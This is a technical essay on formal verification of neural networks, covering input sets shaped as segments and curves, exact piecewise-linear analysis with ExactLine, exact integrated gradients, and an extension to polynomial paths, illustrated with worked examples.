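# Curves and higher-dimensional regions as input specifications in neural network verification

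## Input sets in verification, from single points to parametrised shapes

Neural network verification uses formal methods to try to prove facts about a trained network's outputs. Testing runs the network on one input at a time, so it can find a failure but cannot rule one out when there are infinitely many possible inputs. A verifier, the program that does the proving, handles a whole set of inputs at once. As Albarghouthi observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. People therefore verify narrower properties. For example, they verify that small changes to a photograph leave its label unchanged, or that a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. Each property consists of a set of inputs, called the input specification, and a set of acceptable outputs.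 In most published work, the input specification is a small ball around one example.

### Networks made of flat pieces

A feed-forward network sends a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Layer i multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix W of learned weights, adds a vector b of learned biases, and applies an activation function to each component of the result. With the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common activation, this reads:

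z₀ = x,  sᵢ = Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  zᵢ = max(0, sᵢ)

The components of these vectors are the neurons. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, it has one output per class, and the largest output determines the label.

A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged (it is "on") or outputs zero (it is "off"). For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, every layer is an affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and so is the whole network. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, which has flat sides because each condition of the form "this neuron is on" is a linear inequality given the pattern of the layers before it. Finitely many of these regions cover the input space, so the network is called piecewise linear. Networks with convolutions and max-pooling are still piecewise linear, but sigmoid and tanh activations break this property.

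Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an example that can be checked by hand. A one-layer network takes an applicant's age and income in thousands of dollars and returns a loan-approval score, max(0, −1.7·age + income + 3), and a premium, max(0, 2·age − 1.3·income + 3). An applicant aged 20 who earns $30,000 expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 by age 30. Along this straight path, the score stays at zero until age 23⅓, and the premium falls to zero at age 26⅔. The path crosses three linear regions, so three affine formulas describe the output at all of its infinitely many points.

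### The question and the possible answers

The verification question is whether a network f maps every point in an input specification X to a point in the set Y of acceptable outputs, written f(X) ⊆ Y. A point in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) turn this question into a minimisation. They append a few layers that compute a single number, positive exactly when the output is acceptable, and check whether its minimum over X is positive. For a classifier, that number is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes.

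A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A verifier that is sound but incomplete can also answer "unknown", which leaves open whether the network satisfies the property.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation because the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In 2018, Zhang, Weng and colleagues noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours to find the nearest misclassified input for a network with 300 neurons. Their own incomplete method, CROWN, handled more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, but it gave a guaranteed lower bound on the safe distance rather than the exact value. Tools have since become much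 faster, but the trade-off between completeness and speed remains.

Soundness in this sense concerns the network as a function on real numbers, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls the theoretical network. Deployed code rounds its arithmetic, and rounding can change the answer near a decision boundary. The field's annual competition had to change its rules because of this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a claimed counterexample must now lie exactly in the input specification. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with a point just outside the set.

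### Three tools

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues illustrates how verifiers compute. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −2 and 2. Its two hidden neurons are a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), and its output is y = −a − b. The property to prove is y > −5, which holds because a and b are never positive together, so y equals −|x₁ + x₂| and cannot go below −4.

Interval bounds replace every number in the network with a range and pass the ranges through layer by layer. Here x₁ + x₂ lies in [−4, 4], so a and b each lie in [0, 4], and y lies in [−8, 0]. Since −8 is below −5, the answer is "unknown". The ranges don't capture that a and b depend on the same inputs, so the bound of −8 comes from letting both equal 4 at once. The method takes very little compute, but the bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

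Linear bounds keep that record. For each neuron, the verifier stores one linear function that lies below it and one that lies above. If the input s of a ReLU ranges over [l, u] with l negative and u positive, the output lies below the line u(s − l)/(u − l) and above λs for any slope λ between 0 and 1. These bounds are a relaxation, which means they replace the bent graph of the ReLU with a larger, simpler region that contains it. The verifier then substitutes the bounds backwards until only the network's inputs remain. In the toy network, a ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 2 and b ≤ −½(x₁ + x₂) + 2. The terms in x₁ + x₂ cancel in the sum, which gives y ≥ −4 and proves the property. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) present in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, works this way. In their example, the two outputs of a small classifier have the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These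 overlap, so they don't show which output is larger, but back-substituting the difference between the outputs shows that it is always at least 1. CROWN uses the same idea for any activation function that fits between two lines. Its last step is to minimise a linear function w·x + c over X. When X is a ball of radius ε around x₀, the minimum is w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm dual to the one that defines the ball.

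When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into two or more parts, bounds each part separately, drops those it has proved and splits the rest again. A counterexample in any part ends the search. The verifier can split the input set, or it can split on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. For the toy network, even plain intervals are enough once the square of inputs is cut into its four quadrants. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, b is zero and a is at most 4. Where they have opposite signs, a and b are each at most 2. Where both are negative, a is zero and b is at most 4, so y ≥ −4 in all four quadrants. For a ReLU network, enough neuron splits leave no relaxed ReLUs, so the procedure can be complete even though its bounds alone are not. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound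 on graphics processors.

### The shapes X can take

The smallest input specification is a single point, which can be checked by running the network once (up to rounding). The next most familiar is the norm ball, the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε for some chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any one coordinate, the ball is a box, and a specification file describes it with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Checking every input separately is infeasible even for small images. Singh and colleagues point out that allowing just two values for each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

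A segment is the set of mixtures (1 − t)q + t·r of two inputs q and r, with t running from 0 to 1. The loan applicant's ten years form a segment. A curve also has a single parameter t, but the path traced by its points g(t) may bend. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, which is the smallest convex set containing them. Equivalently, it is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Segments, triangles and boxes are polytopes, but a curve that bends is not.

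All of these sets can be written as X = {g(θ) : θ in Θ}, where g is a function that produces inputs and Θ is the set of allowed parameters, usually a box or an interval. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) uses this form for semantic transformations, which are changes a person would describe in words, such as rotating an image or shifting its colours. The original image is fixed, and θ holds the parameters of the transformation. The ordinary ball is a special case with one parameter per pixel value. A generative model also fits the form, with g as the model and θ as a code in its latent space.

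Standard tools have been slow to support parametrised shapes. Competition specifications are combinations of linear constraints, typically boxes or unions of boxes. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the specification language, handles nonlinear operations, so a benchmark could in principle state a curved input set directly.

### Counting dials instead of pixels

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. Rotating the image continuously through ten degrees traces a curve in this space. All 3,072 coordinates vary along the curve as edges pass over the pixels, but the angle alone determines each image's position on it. The intrinsic dimension of an input set is the number of free parameters needed to specify a point in it, so this curve has intrinsic dimension one.

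Most everyday image changes need few parameters. Mohapatra and colleagues count one each for rotation, hue, saturation and lightness, and two for brightness and contrast together. Shifting an image by whole pixels takes two parameters and covering part of it with a square patch takes three, but these take finitely many values, so a computer can try them all. Rotation angles vary continuously, so they can't all be tried. Testing a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees still leaves untested angles in every gap of about 0.00009 degrees. The number of parameters can also be higher than the dimension of the set of images they produce. For example, changing the hue of a grey picture does nothing, so the "curve" is a single point.

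An otherwise intractable analysis can be fast when the input set has low intrinsic dimension. Analysing the whole input space requires either exponential time or a loss of precision. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided both by restricting the network to a line, which every linear region intersects in an interval. Their later tool *SyReNN* (2021) does the same for two-dimensional polytopes, and they leave higher dimensions to future work.

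### Why a ball around the image does not serve

An ordinary verifier could instead check a ball large enough to contain every rotated version of the image. A proof for the whole ball would be valid for the rotations, but the ball has to be so large that the proof may fail.

Suppose an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 shows a white line one pixel wide on a black background. Rotating the image by two degrees moves a point on the line fifteen pixels from the centre by about half a pixel. Interpolation then reduces the pixel at the point's original position from 1 to about 0.5, so an ℓ∞ ball around the original image needs a radius of about 0.5 to contain the rotated one. A ball of radius 0.5 around any image also contains the uniform mid-grey image, because every value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. A slightly larger ball contains a faint, low-contrast copy of every other image.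 No classifier can label the whole ball around a 7 as "7" and the whole ball around a 1 as "1", because the two balls overlap. At four degrees, the point moves a full pixel, the required radius is 1, and the ball contains every possible image.

Photographs have softer edges than this, so the numbers are less extreme, and the Euclidean norm behaves differently because it adds up moderate changes over many pixels. The mismatch still shows in experiments. Mohapatra and colleagues tested verification on handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. When they gave the verifier the transformation's parameters directly, it could prove safe a parameter range two to three orders of magnitude larger than when they converted the change into a norm ball. The norm ball is a weak baseline, however, and *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) warns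 that bounds propagated through an image transformation are often loose or uninformative.

### The convex-hull obstacle

The convex hull of the curve encloses it more tightly than the ball does. It is the smallest convex set that contains the curve, but it can still be too large.

The convex hull of the parabola (t, t²), for t between −1 and 1, is the region between the curve and the horizontal line at height 1. It contains (0, 1), the midpoint of the endpoints (−1, 1) and (1, 1), but the only point of the curve with first coordinate 0 is (0, 0). If a network gives acceptable outputs all along the curve but an unacceptable one at (0, 1), the property holds on the curve but not on the whole hull. A sound verifier that starts by replacing the curve with its hull cannot prove the property for the curve, even with tighter bounds later or more running time. If the verifier is also complete, it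 will return a counterexample such as (0, 1), which no value of t produces. Similarly, averaging a photograph turned ten degrees left with the same photograph turned ten degrees right gives a double exposure, which is not a rotation of the original.

The same obstacle affects verifiers that use linear bounds, even if they never compute a hull. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull, because its value at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points. The bounds on the first layer are therefore the same for both sets. Back-substitution turns the bounds on later layers into linear functions of the input, so those are the same too. DeepPoly or CROWN, working in pixel coordinates, thus gives the same answer for the curve and its hull. This would lose no precision if the network were affine and the property a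 single linear inequality. But ReLUs make the network nonlinear, so the property can hold on the curve and fail elsewhere in the hull.

The verifier can remedy this in two ways. It can keep θ as its variable and analyse the composed function f(g(θ)), which makes the curve's shape part of the network, or it can split the range of t. Splitting the parabola at t = 0 leaves two narrow regions, each between the curve and a chord. Neither contains the point (0, 1), and the largest vertical gap between curve and chord drops from 1 to ¼.

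## Exact analysis along a line segment

A verifier can compute the output of a piecewise-linear network exactly along a line segment of inputs, without relaxation. It can cut the segment wherever the network switches from one affine formula to another, and the outputs at the cuts determine the output everywhere between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur published this method as ExactLine in 2019.

Let the segment run from input Q to input R. ExactLine returns a list of points P₁, …, Pₙ in order along the segment, with P₁ = Q and Pₙ = R, such that the network f is affine on each piece between neighbouring points. The points strictly between Q and R are the breakpoints. Affine functions preserve ratios along a line, so for any α between 0 and 1:

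f((1 − α)Pᵢ + αPᵢ₊₁) = (1 − α) f(Pᵢ) + α f(Pᵢ₊₁)

The points and their outputs describe the network completely on the segment, so there is no need to store a matrix for each piece. The list may contain unnecessary points, for instance where a neuron switches off but does not affect the output. Deleting these gives the shortest valid list, which is unique. On real networks, the algorithm usually returns this shortest list.

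### How the breakpoints arise

An affine layer maps a segment to a segment and adds no breakpoints, so the algorithm only has to apply the layer to the existing points. Affine layers include fully connected layers, convolutions, and batch normalisation, which in a trained network only rescales and shifts each value by fixed amounts.

A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever one of its inputs changes sign. Write Q and R now for the two ends of the segment as it enters this layer. At a fraction α of the way along, coordinate i equals Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ). This is a straight-line function of α, so it crosses zero at most once, at

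α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)

The algorithm computes this fraction for every coordinate, discards values outside the range from 0 to 1, and sorts the rest. A coordinate with Qᵢ = Rᵢ never crosses zero, so it adds nothing.

After the first ReLU layer, the image of the segment is a chain of straight pieces. The algorithm treats each piece as a new segment and passes it to the next layer, which may cut it again. The network up to that layer is affine on each piece, so a cut two thirds of the way along a piece corresponds to the input two thirds of the way along the matching piece of the original segment. Sometimes a piece collapses to a single point, for example when every neuron in a layer is off. Later layers can't split a point, so the algorithm leaves such a piece whole.

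### The loan example in full

The loan network from the previous section is a small example of this. Before the ReLU, the approval score is −1.7·age + income + 3 and the premium is 2·age − 1.3·income + 3. The applicant's path runs from Q = (20, 30) to R = (30, 50).

The affine part maps Q to (−1, 4) and R to (2, −2). Along the segment, the first coordinate rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero at α = 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. The second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at α = −4/(−2 − 4) = 2/3. The two breakpoints are therefore one third and two thirds of the way from Q to R.

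| α | Age | Income | Before the ReLU | Score | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | (−1, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 23⅓ | 36⅔ | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 26⅔ | 43⅓ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | (2, −2) | 2 | 0 |

On the first piece, the score is zero and the premium is 2·age − 1.3·income + 3. On the second, the premium has the same formula and the score is −1.7·age + income + 3. On the third, the score keeps that formula and the premium is zero.

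To illustrate composition, suppose the lender adds a second layer with one neuron, max(0, premium − score). The difference premium − score is 4, 2, −1 and −2 at the four points in the table, so it changes sign only on the middle piece. Applying the ReLU formula to that piece gives −2/(−1 − 2) = 2/3, so the new breakpoint lies two thirds of the way along it, at α = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3) = 5/9, or an age of about 25.6.

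### From breakpoints to a proof

Suppose the set Y of acceptable outputs is convex. If the outputs at both ends of a piece lie in Y, then so does the straight line between them, which contains the outputs of every other point in the piece. If the output at some Pᵢ lies outside Y, then Pᵢ is a counterexample. Checking the finitely many Pᵢ therefore decides whether the property holds on the whole input segment, as *SyReNN* explains for polytopes in general. In exact arithmetic, the procedure is sound and complete.

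In the loan example, the sum of score and premium is 4, 2, 1 and 2 at the four points, so it never falls below 1 on the applicant's path. Someone who tested only ages 20, 25 and 30 would see 4, 1.5 and 2, and might wrongly conclude that 1.5 is the minimum.

Checking only the points in the table can miss violations when the set of acceptable outputs is not convex. For example, the acceptable set for the property "at least one of the two outputs is zero" is two half-axes joined at a corner. The property holds at all four points in the table but fails at age 25, where the score is 0.5 and the premium is 1. Each output is a known linear function of α on each piece, so solving a few linear inequalities gives the values of α that violate the property.

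Many useful properties are convex. For example, "the label stays the same" means that one class scores at least as high as each of the others, which is a set of linear inequalities. If the label changes, solving for the α at which two scores are equal locates the decision boundary exactly.

### MaxPool and other piecewise-linear layers

A MaxPool layer divides its input into small windows and passes on the largest value in each. It is affine as long as the same coordinate stays the largest. The algorithm starts at Q with the largest coordinate m and computes, for every other coordinate i in the window, the fraction at which i would overtake m:

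α = (Qᵢ − Qₘ) / ((Rₘ − Qₘ) − (Rᵢ − Qᵢ))

The smallest such fraction ahead of the current position is the next breakpoint. Coordinate i then becomes the largest, and the search continues from there until R. With s values in a window, the largest one can change up to about s times, and each change requires a new comparison with all the others, so the work per window grows as s². When a ReLU follows, the algorithm can skip any change that occurs while the maximum is below zero, since the ReLU outputs zero on both sides of it.

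The algorithm also handles any other piecewise-linear layer if it is given the flat boundaries between the layer's affine parts. It checks whether Q and R lie on opposite sides of each boundary and, if they do, adds the point where the segment crosses it. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same layer-by-layer procedure for activation functions with any fixed number of bends.

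### How many pieces there are

The number of pieces determines how much computation the analysis takes. In the worst case it grows as d^l for l ReLU layers of d neurons each, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most neurons never change sign on a given segment. On three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, they measured averages of roughly 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces on the line from a black image to a test photograph. Two years later, the *SyReNN* tool analysed 100 lines on a desktop processor in 20.8, 183.3 and 615.5 seconds for small, medium and large convolutional networks, or about 0.2 to 6 seconds per line.

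Qi and colleagues also found counts far below the theoretical maximum in small fully connected networks, both at random initialisation and after training. One of their experiments suggests why training might not approach that maximum. They trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce one-dimensional functions with a known number of pieces. For a function with 4 pieces, the theoretical bound only rules out networks with fewer than 2 neurons, but the smallest networks that succeeded had 108. No network of up to 192 neurons could reproduce a function with 24 pieces. The experiment measures how hard such functions are to learn with one training procedure, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular trained network.

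Restricting the input to a line segment also makes linear regions easier to count. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, even for networks with a single hidden layer, counting them over the whole input space is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. On a segment, a single hidden layer of d neurons produces at most d + 1 linear pieces, and finding them takes d divisions and a sort.

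### A turn that sampling missed

Sotoudeh and Thakur first applied ExactLine to ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. The network they studied takes the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, along with other flight data, and returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

One experiment varied only the intruder's distance in a head-on scenario. Plotted at sampled distances, the advisory appeared to be "weak left" throughout one stretch. ExactLine found an interval of "strong left" within that stretch, between sample points. A denser sample would have caught it, but the necessary density isn't known in advance.

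They also varied the angle while holding the distance fixed. The intruder then moves along an arc around the aircraft, but the path is a straight line segment in the network's input space because the angle is one of the input coordinates.

Overlaying many such lines produced a grid, which showed more pockets of strong turns inside areas of weak ones. It also showed an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can trigger a weak left turn towards the intruder. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this behaviour potentially dangerous. The analysis establishes which advisory the network gives, but it does not model the aircraft's motion afterwards, so it cannot show whether a collision would follow. It also does not check the squares between the grid lines.

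### Exact integrated gradients

The second application is a method for explaining predictions. Integrated gradients assign each input feature, such as a pixel, a share of the credit for the network's output. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, often a black image, and averages the gradient along the segment between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The shares should add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Before ExactLine, people approximated the integral with a left Riemann sum, which averages the gradient at m evenly spaced points, starting from the baseline. They typically raised m until the shares added up to approximately F(x) − F(x′).

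In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant on each piece that ExactLine finds, so the exact integral is a finite sum of one gradient per piece, weighted by the piece's length. The definition of a linear partitioning does not guarantee a constant gradient, because it only constrains the network along the line, and the gradient also depends on the network's behavior just off the line. The ReLU algorithm does guarantee it, because it cuts the line wherever the input to a ReLU changes sign. The result applies to the raw class scores. Converting them to probabilities with a softmax would make the gradient vary within a piece.

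In the loan score example, with Q as the baseline and R as the input, the gradient of the score is zero on the first third of the path and (−1.7, 1) on the rest. Age receives 10 × ⅔ × (−1.7) ≈ −11.3 and income receives 20 × ⅔ × 1 ≈ 13.3, for a total of 2, which equals the change in the score. With four samples, a left sum has a nonzero gradient at only two, so it replaces ⅔ with ½ and gives −8.5 for age and 10 for income. Both attributions are off by about 3, but their total of 1.5 is off by only 0.5 because the errors partly cancel. Checking only the total can therefore understate the errors in the individual attributions.

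The same weakness may help explain the errors that Sotoudeh and Thakur found on the three CIFAR-10 networks. They computed the exact attributions for the test images and compared them with the approximation at the usual number of samples. They then measured how many samples each approximation needed to come within 5% of the exact answer and stay there for the next five sample counts, which helped rule out chance agreement.

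| Network | Average pieces per line | Mean error of the usual approximation | Samples for 5% error, left sum | Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Big | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

The piece and sample counts leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, did better on average, although every network had some images on which it did worse. Computing all 14,065 gradients for one image is not worthwhile when 223 give an error of 5%. The exact method is mainly useful here as a reference for choosing an approximation.

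According to *SyReNN*, the results led the official implementation of integrated gradients to switch to trapezoidal sampling. DEEL's *integrated gradients* documentation page describes the same choice. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, also approximates the integral, by default using Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a weighted average over unevenly spaced points, with 50 steps. Captum can report the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output, but as in the loan example, a small gap doesn't guarantee that the individual attributions are accurate.

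*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) chooses sample points to minimise an approximate error bound, ½ Σ |g′(αᵢ)|(αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ)², where g is the gradient along the path. The derivation uses a Taylor expansion, which assumes that g is smooth, but for the raw scores of a ReLU network g is a step function. Its derivative is zero between jumps, so the bound does not account for the jumps that cause the error.

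Another way to get exact attributions is to change the network. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses polynomial networks for graphs, whose gradient along a line is also a polynomial and can be integrated exactly. The paper also proves that the gap between the summed attributions and the change in the network's output equals the numerical integration error summed over all features, and uses this to justify the gap as a measure of accuracy. The theorem is correct, but errors in different features can cancel, so a small gap doesn't guarantee that each attribution is accurate.

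### Are networks linear near a photograph?

ExactLine also provided a direct test of a well-known explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly around ordinary inputs. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies on this linearity. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error.

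Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line segment between an image and its FGSM version divides into many pieces, with the network affine on each. They also compared the density of pieces, the number per unit of distance, with the density in random directions. For normally trained networks on one of their two image sets, the median ratio of FGSM density to random density was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76. Pieces therefore tended to be denser in adversarial directions, but about a quarter of the lines showed no such excess. For networks trained with DiffAI, a method that trains on bounds computed over whole balls of inputs, the median ratio was 0.98, so the effect was absent.

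The linear explanation could still hold across many pieces if they all had nearly the same slope. To test this, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece. The average difference, weighted by piece length, exceeded 250%, and they concluded that the data falsified the explanation's core assumption.

That conclusion holds for the strict assumption that both images lie in one linear region, but the output may still be roughly linear when they don't. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared the class scores of a large image classifier with their linear approximation at 100 steps along adversarial directions, and found that the two stayed close. It describes networks as almost linear at an intermediate, "mesoscopic" scale, though less so in adversarial directions than in random ones. Both sets of results can be true because a function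 can bend thousands of times and still stay near a straight line. Also, the change in output along a line depends only on the gradient's component in that direction, while the 250% figure compares full gradients with thousands of components.

Networks trained to resist adversarial changes had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input. This held for DiffAI and for PGD training, which repeatedly searches for adversarial examples and trains on them. The experiment doesn't establish whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, robust training happens to remove pieces, or something else causes both. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) later formally defined the density of linear regions near a data set, extending the idea beyond single lines.

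### What limits the method

ExactLine handles only piecewise-linear layers. That excludes sigmoid, tanh, and the attention mechanism in transformers, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Sotoudeh and Thakur proposed enclosing functions such as tanh between linear bounds, but the result would then be a relaxation.

Network size is a practical limit. On networks for ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, analyzing a single line took over an hour in 2019, mostly because of very large MaxPool layers. Storing the hidden values at thousands of breakpoints often required hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the implementation divides the segment when necessary. All the reported experiments ran on CPUs. The 2019 paper and *SyReNN* (2021) both list the use of GPUs as future work.

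Both implementations also use floating-point arithmetic, so each breakpoint may be slightly misplaced. Sotoudeh and Thakur judged these errors small in practice, but even a small error could invalidate a proof when an output lies very close to the edge of the acceptable set. *SyReNN* describes two remedies: replacing floating-point numbers with exact fractions in the code, or rechecking the result at higher precision. Either would settle whether the property holds for the theoretical network, but not for the deployed code.

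An exact result for a line segment does not cover inputs off the segment. The loan applicant on the original path has a score of zero at age 20, but another 20-year-old who earns $32,000 instead of $30,000 has a score of 1. Analyzing a segment inside a norm ball can therefore refute a property of the ball but cannot prove it. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggested using ExactLine as a quick search for counterexamples before running a slower complete verifier. The conference's meta-review noted some concerns about the work's significance but recommended acceptance for its potential future use.

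Some work that could use ExactLine samples points instead. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) counts how often a classifier's label changes along lines between inputs, using 200 grid points per line on the grounds that evaluating infinitely many is impossible. For a piecewise-linear classifier, ExactLine would give the exact count. The approximation may be adequate here, since adding more points changed the results little.

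The algorithm also requires a straight path. Along a curved path, the input to a first-layer neuron can cross zero several times, so one division per neuron no longer finds every breakpoint. Qi and colleagues likewise state their bound on the number of pieces only for straight paths, and it does not in general extend to curves.

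## Exact and approximate analysis along a curve

A braking car can produce inputs that follow a curve. Suppose a network takes the car's distance from an obstacle and its speed as inputs. The car starts braking 49 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and loses 5 metres per second every second. After t seconds its distance is 49 − 20t + 2.5t² and its speed is 20 − 5t, so the inputs move along a parabola during the four seconds of braking.

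Exact analysis is still possible for a curve whose coordinates are polynomials in t. ExactLine's layer-by-layer method still works if a root finder replaces the single division it performs for each neuron. This extension follows from an elementary derivation but has not been tested. Sotoudeh and Thakur's theorems and experiments cover only straight segments, so their running times may not hold for curves.

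### Polynomials through the layers

A polynomial curve of degree p has the form

γ(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … + aₚtᵖ

where each aₖ is a vector with one entry per input coordinate. For the braking car, a₀ = (49, 20), a₁ = (−20, −5) and a₂ = (2.5, 0). A straight segment is the case p = 1.

An affine layer acts on the coefficients one at a time:

Wγ(t) + b = (Wa₀ + b) + (Wa₁)t + … + (Waₚ)tᵖ

The result is another polynomial curve of the same degree, and computing it takes p + 1 matrix–vector products.

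At a ReLU layer, each neuron's input is a polynomial s(t), and the neuron can switch only at a real root of s. Suppose a neuron in the car's controller computes the distance minus two seconds' travel at the current speed. Its input is 9 − 10t + 2.5t², which has roots at about 1.37 and 2.63 seconds, so the neuron is on at first, off between the roots, and on again afterward. On a straight segment, this neuron's input would be linear in t, so it could switch at most once.

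Between two neighbouring roots the neuron outputs either s(t) or zero, and neither has a higher degree than s. So after any number of layers, every neuron's output is still a polynomial of degree at most p on each piece. Layers that multiply values together could raise the degree above p. Squaring every activation, for example, would double the degree at each layer.

The number of cuts does grow. A polynomial of degree p that isn't zero everywhere has at most p real roots, so one neuron can switch up to p times on each existing piece. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) includes a proof that each neuron adds at most one switch per piece when the pieces are affine. The extra switches can compound from layer to layer, which raises the worst-case number of pieces.

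Tracking the cuts is slightly simpler for a polynomial curve than for a line. ExactLine computes each cut as a fraction of a hidden segment and then converts it to a position on the input segment. With a polynomial curve, every layer's polynomials are written in the original parameter t, so a root found in any layer is already a position on the input curve. The method also handles MaxPool, because the largest entry in a window can change only where the difference between two entries is zero, and that difference is also a polynomial of degree at most p.

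### A parabola that its convex hull cannot settle

The parabola γ(t) = (t, t²), for t between −1 and 1, is small enough to work through by hand. Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − x₂ + 0.5

and try to prove that f is positive on the curve. (A strictly layered network can carry x₂ past the ReLUs as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).)

On the curve, the inputs to the two neurons are t and −t. Both are zero only at t = 0, which divides the curve into two pieces. The output is −t − t² + 0.5 for negative t and t − t² + 0.5 for positive t, or |t| − t² + 0.5 overall. Since t² never exceeds |t| on this range, the output is at least 0.5 and the property holds with a comfortable margin.

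However, f equals 0 + 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 at the hull point (0, 1), so no sound analysis of the whole hull can prove that f is positive.

Splitting the curve once, at t = 0, fixes this. The convex hull of the right half lies between the parabola and the chord from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so x₂ ≤ x₁ and f = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0.5. The same bound holds for the left half by symmetry. The two convex sets therefore give the same lower bound as the exact analysis.

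The same split doesn't help a verifier that encloses each half in a box, because the box around the right half is the unit square, which still contains (0, 1). Boxes work with more splitting. On a stretch of the right half from t = u to t = v, interval bounds give f ≥ u − v² + 0.5. Cutting the right half at t = 0.5 and t = 0.75 gives lower bounds of 0.25, 0.4375 and 0.25 on the three stretches, so six boxes are enough for the whole curve.

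### Why the ends of a piece are not enough

On a straight segment, checking the outputs at the endpoints and breakpoints is enough to verify any convex property. The parabola network shows that this can fail on a curve. Its output f is 0.5 at both ends (t = −1 and t = 1) and at the only breakpoint (t = 0), but it rises to 0.75 at t = ±0.5. Applying the rule for segments would therefore lead to the false conclusion that f is constant and stays below 0.7.

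The verifier therefore has to find the minimum or maximum over each piece. A linear inequality on the outputs becomes a polynomial inequality in t, and a polynomial on an interval takes its extreme values at the ends or where its derivative is zero. The derivative has degree at most p − 1, so there are at most p − 1 interior points to check unless the polynomial is constant. For a quadratic curve there is at most one, which can be found with a single division.

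The same problem can occur in the next layer. Suppose a neuron there computes ReLU(f − 0.6). Its input is −0.1 at all three of those points, so it appears to be off everywhere. Solving t − t² − 0.1 = 0 shows that it switches on at t ≈ 0.113 and off at t ≈ 0.887, with two matching switches on the left. This one second-layer neuron therefore cuts a curve of degree 2 in four places, two on each piece.

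A first-layer neuron can also switch twice. Add ReLU(x₂ − 0.25) to the original network. Its input on the curve is t² − 0.25, so it is on near both ends and off between t = −0.5 and t = 0.5. If the output subtracts this neuron from f, there are four pieces:

| Range of t | Output on the piece | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −2t² − t + 0.75 | −0.25, at t = −1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −t² − t + 0.5 | 0.5, at t = 0 |
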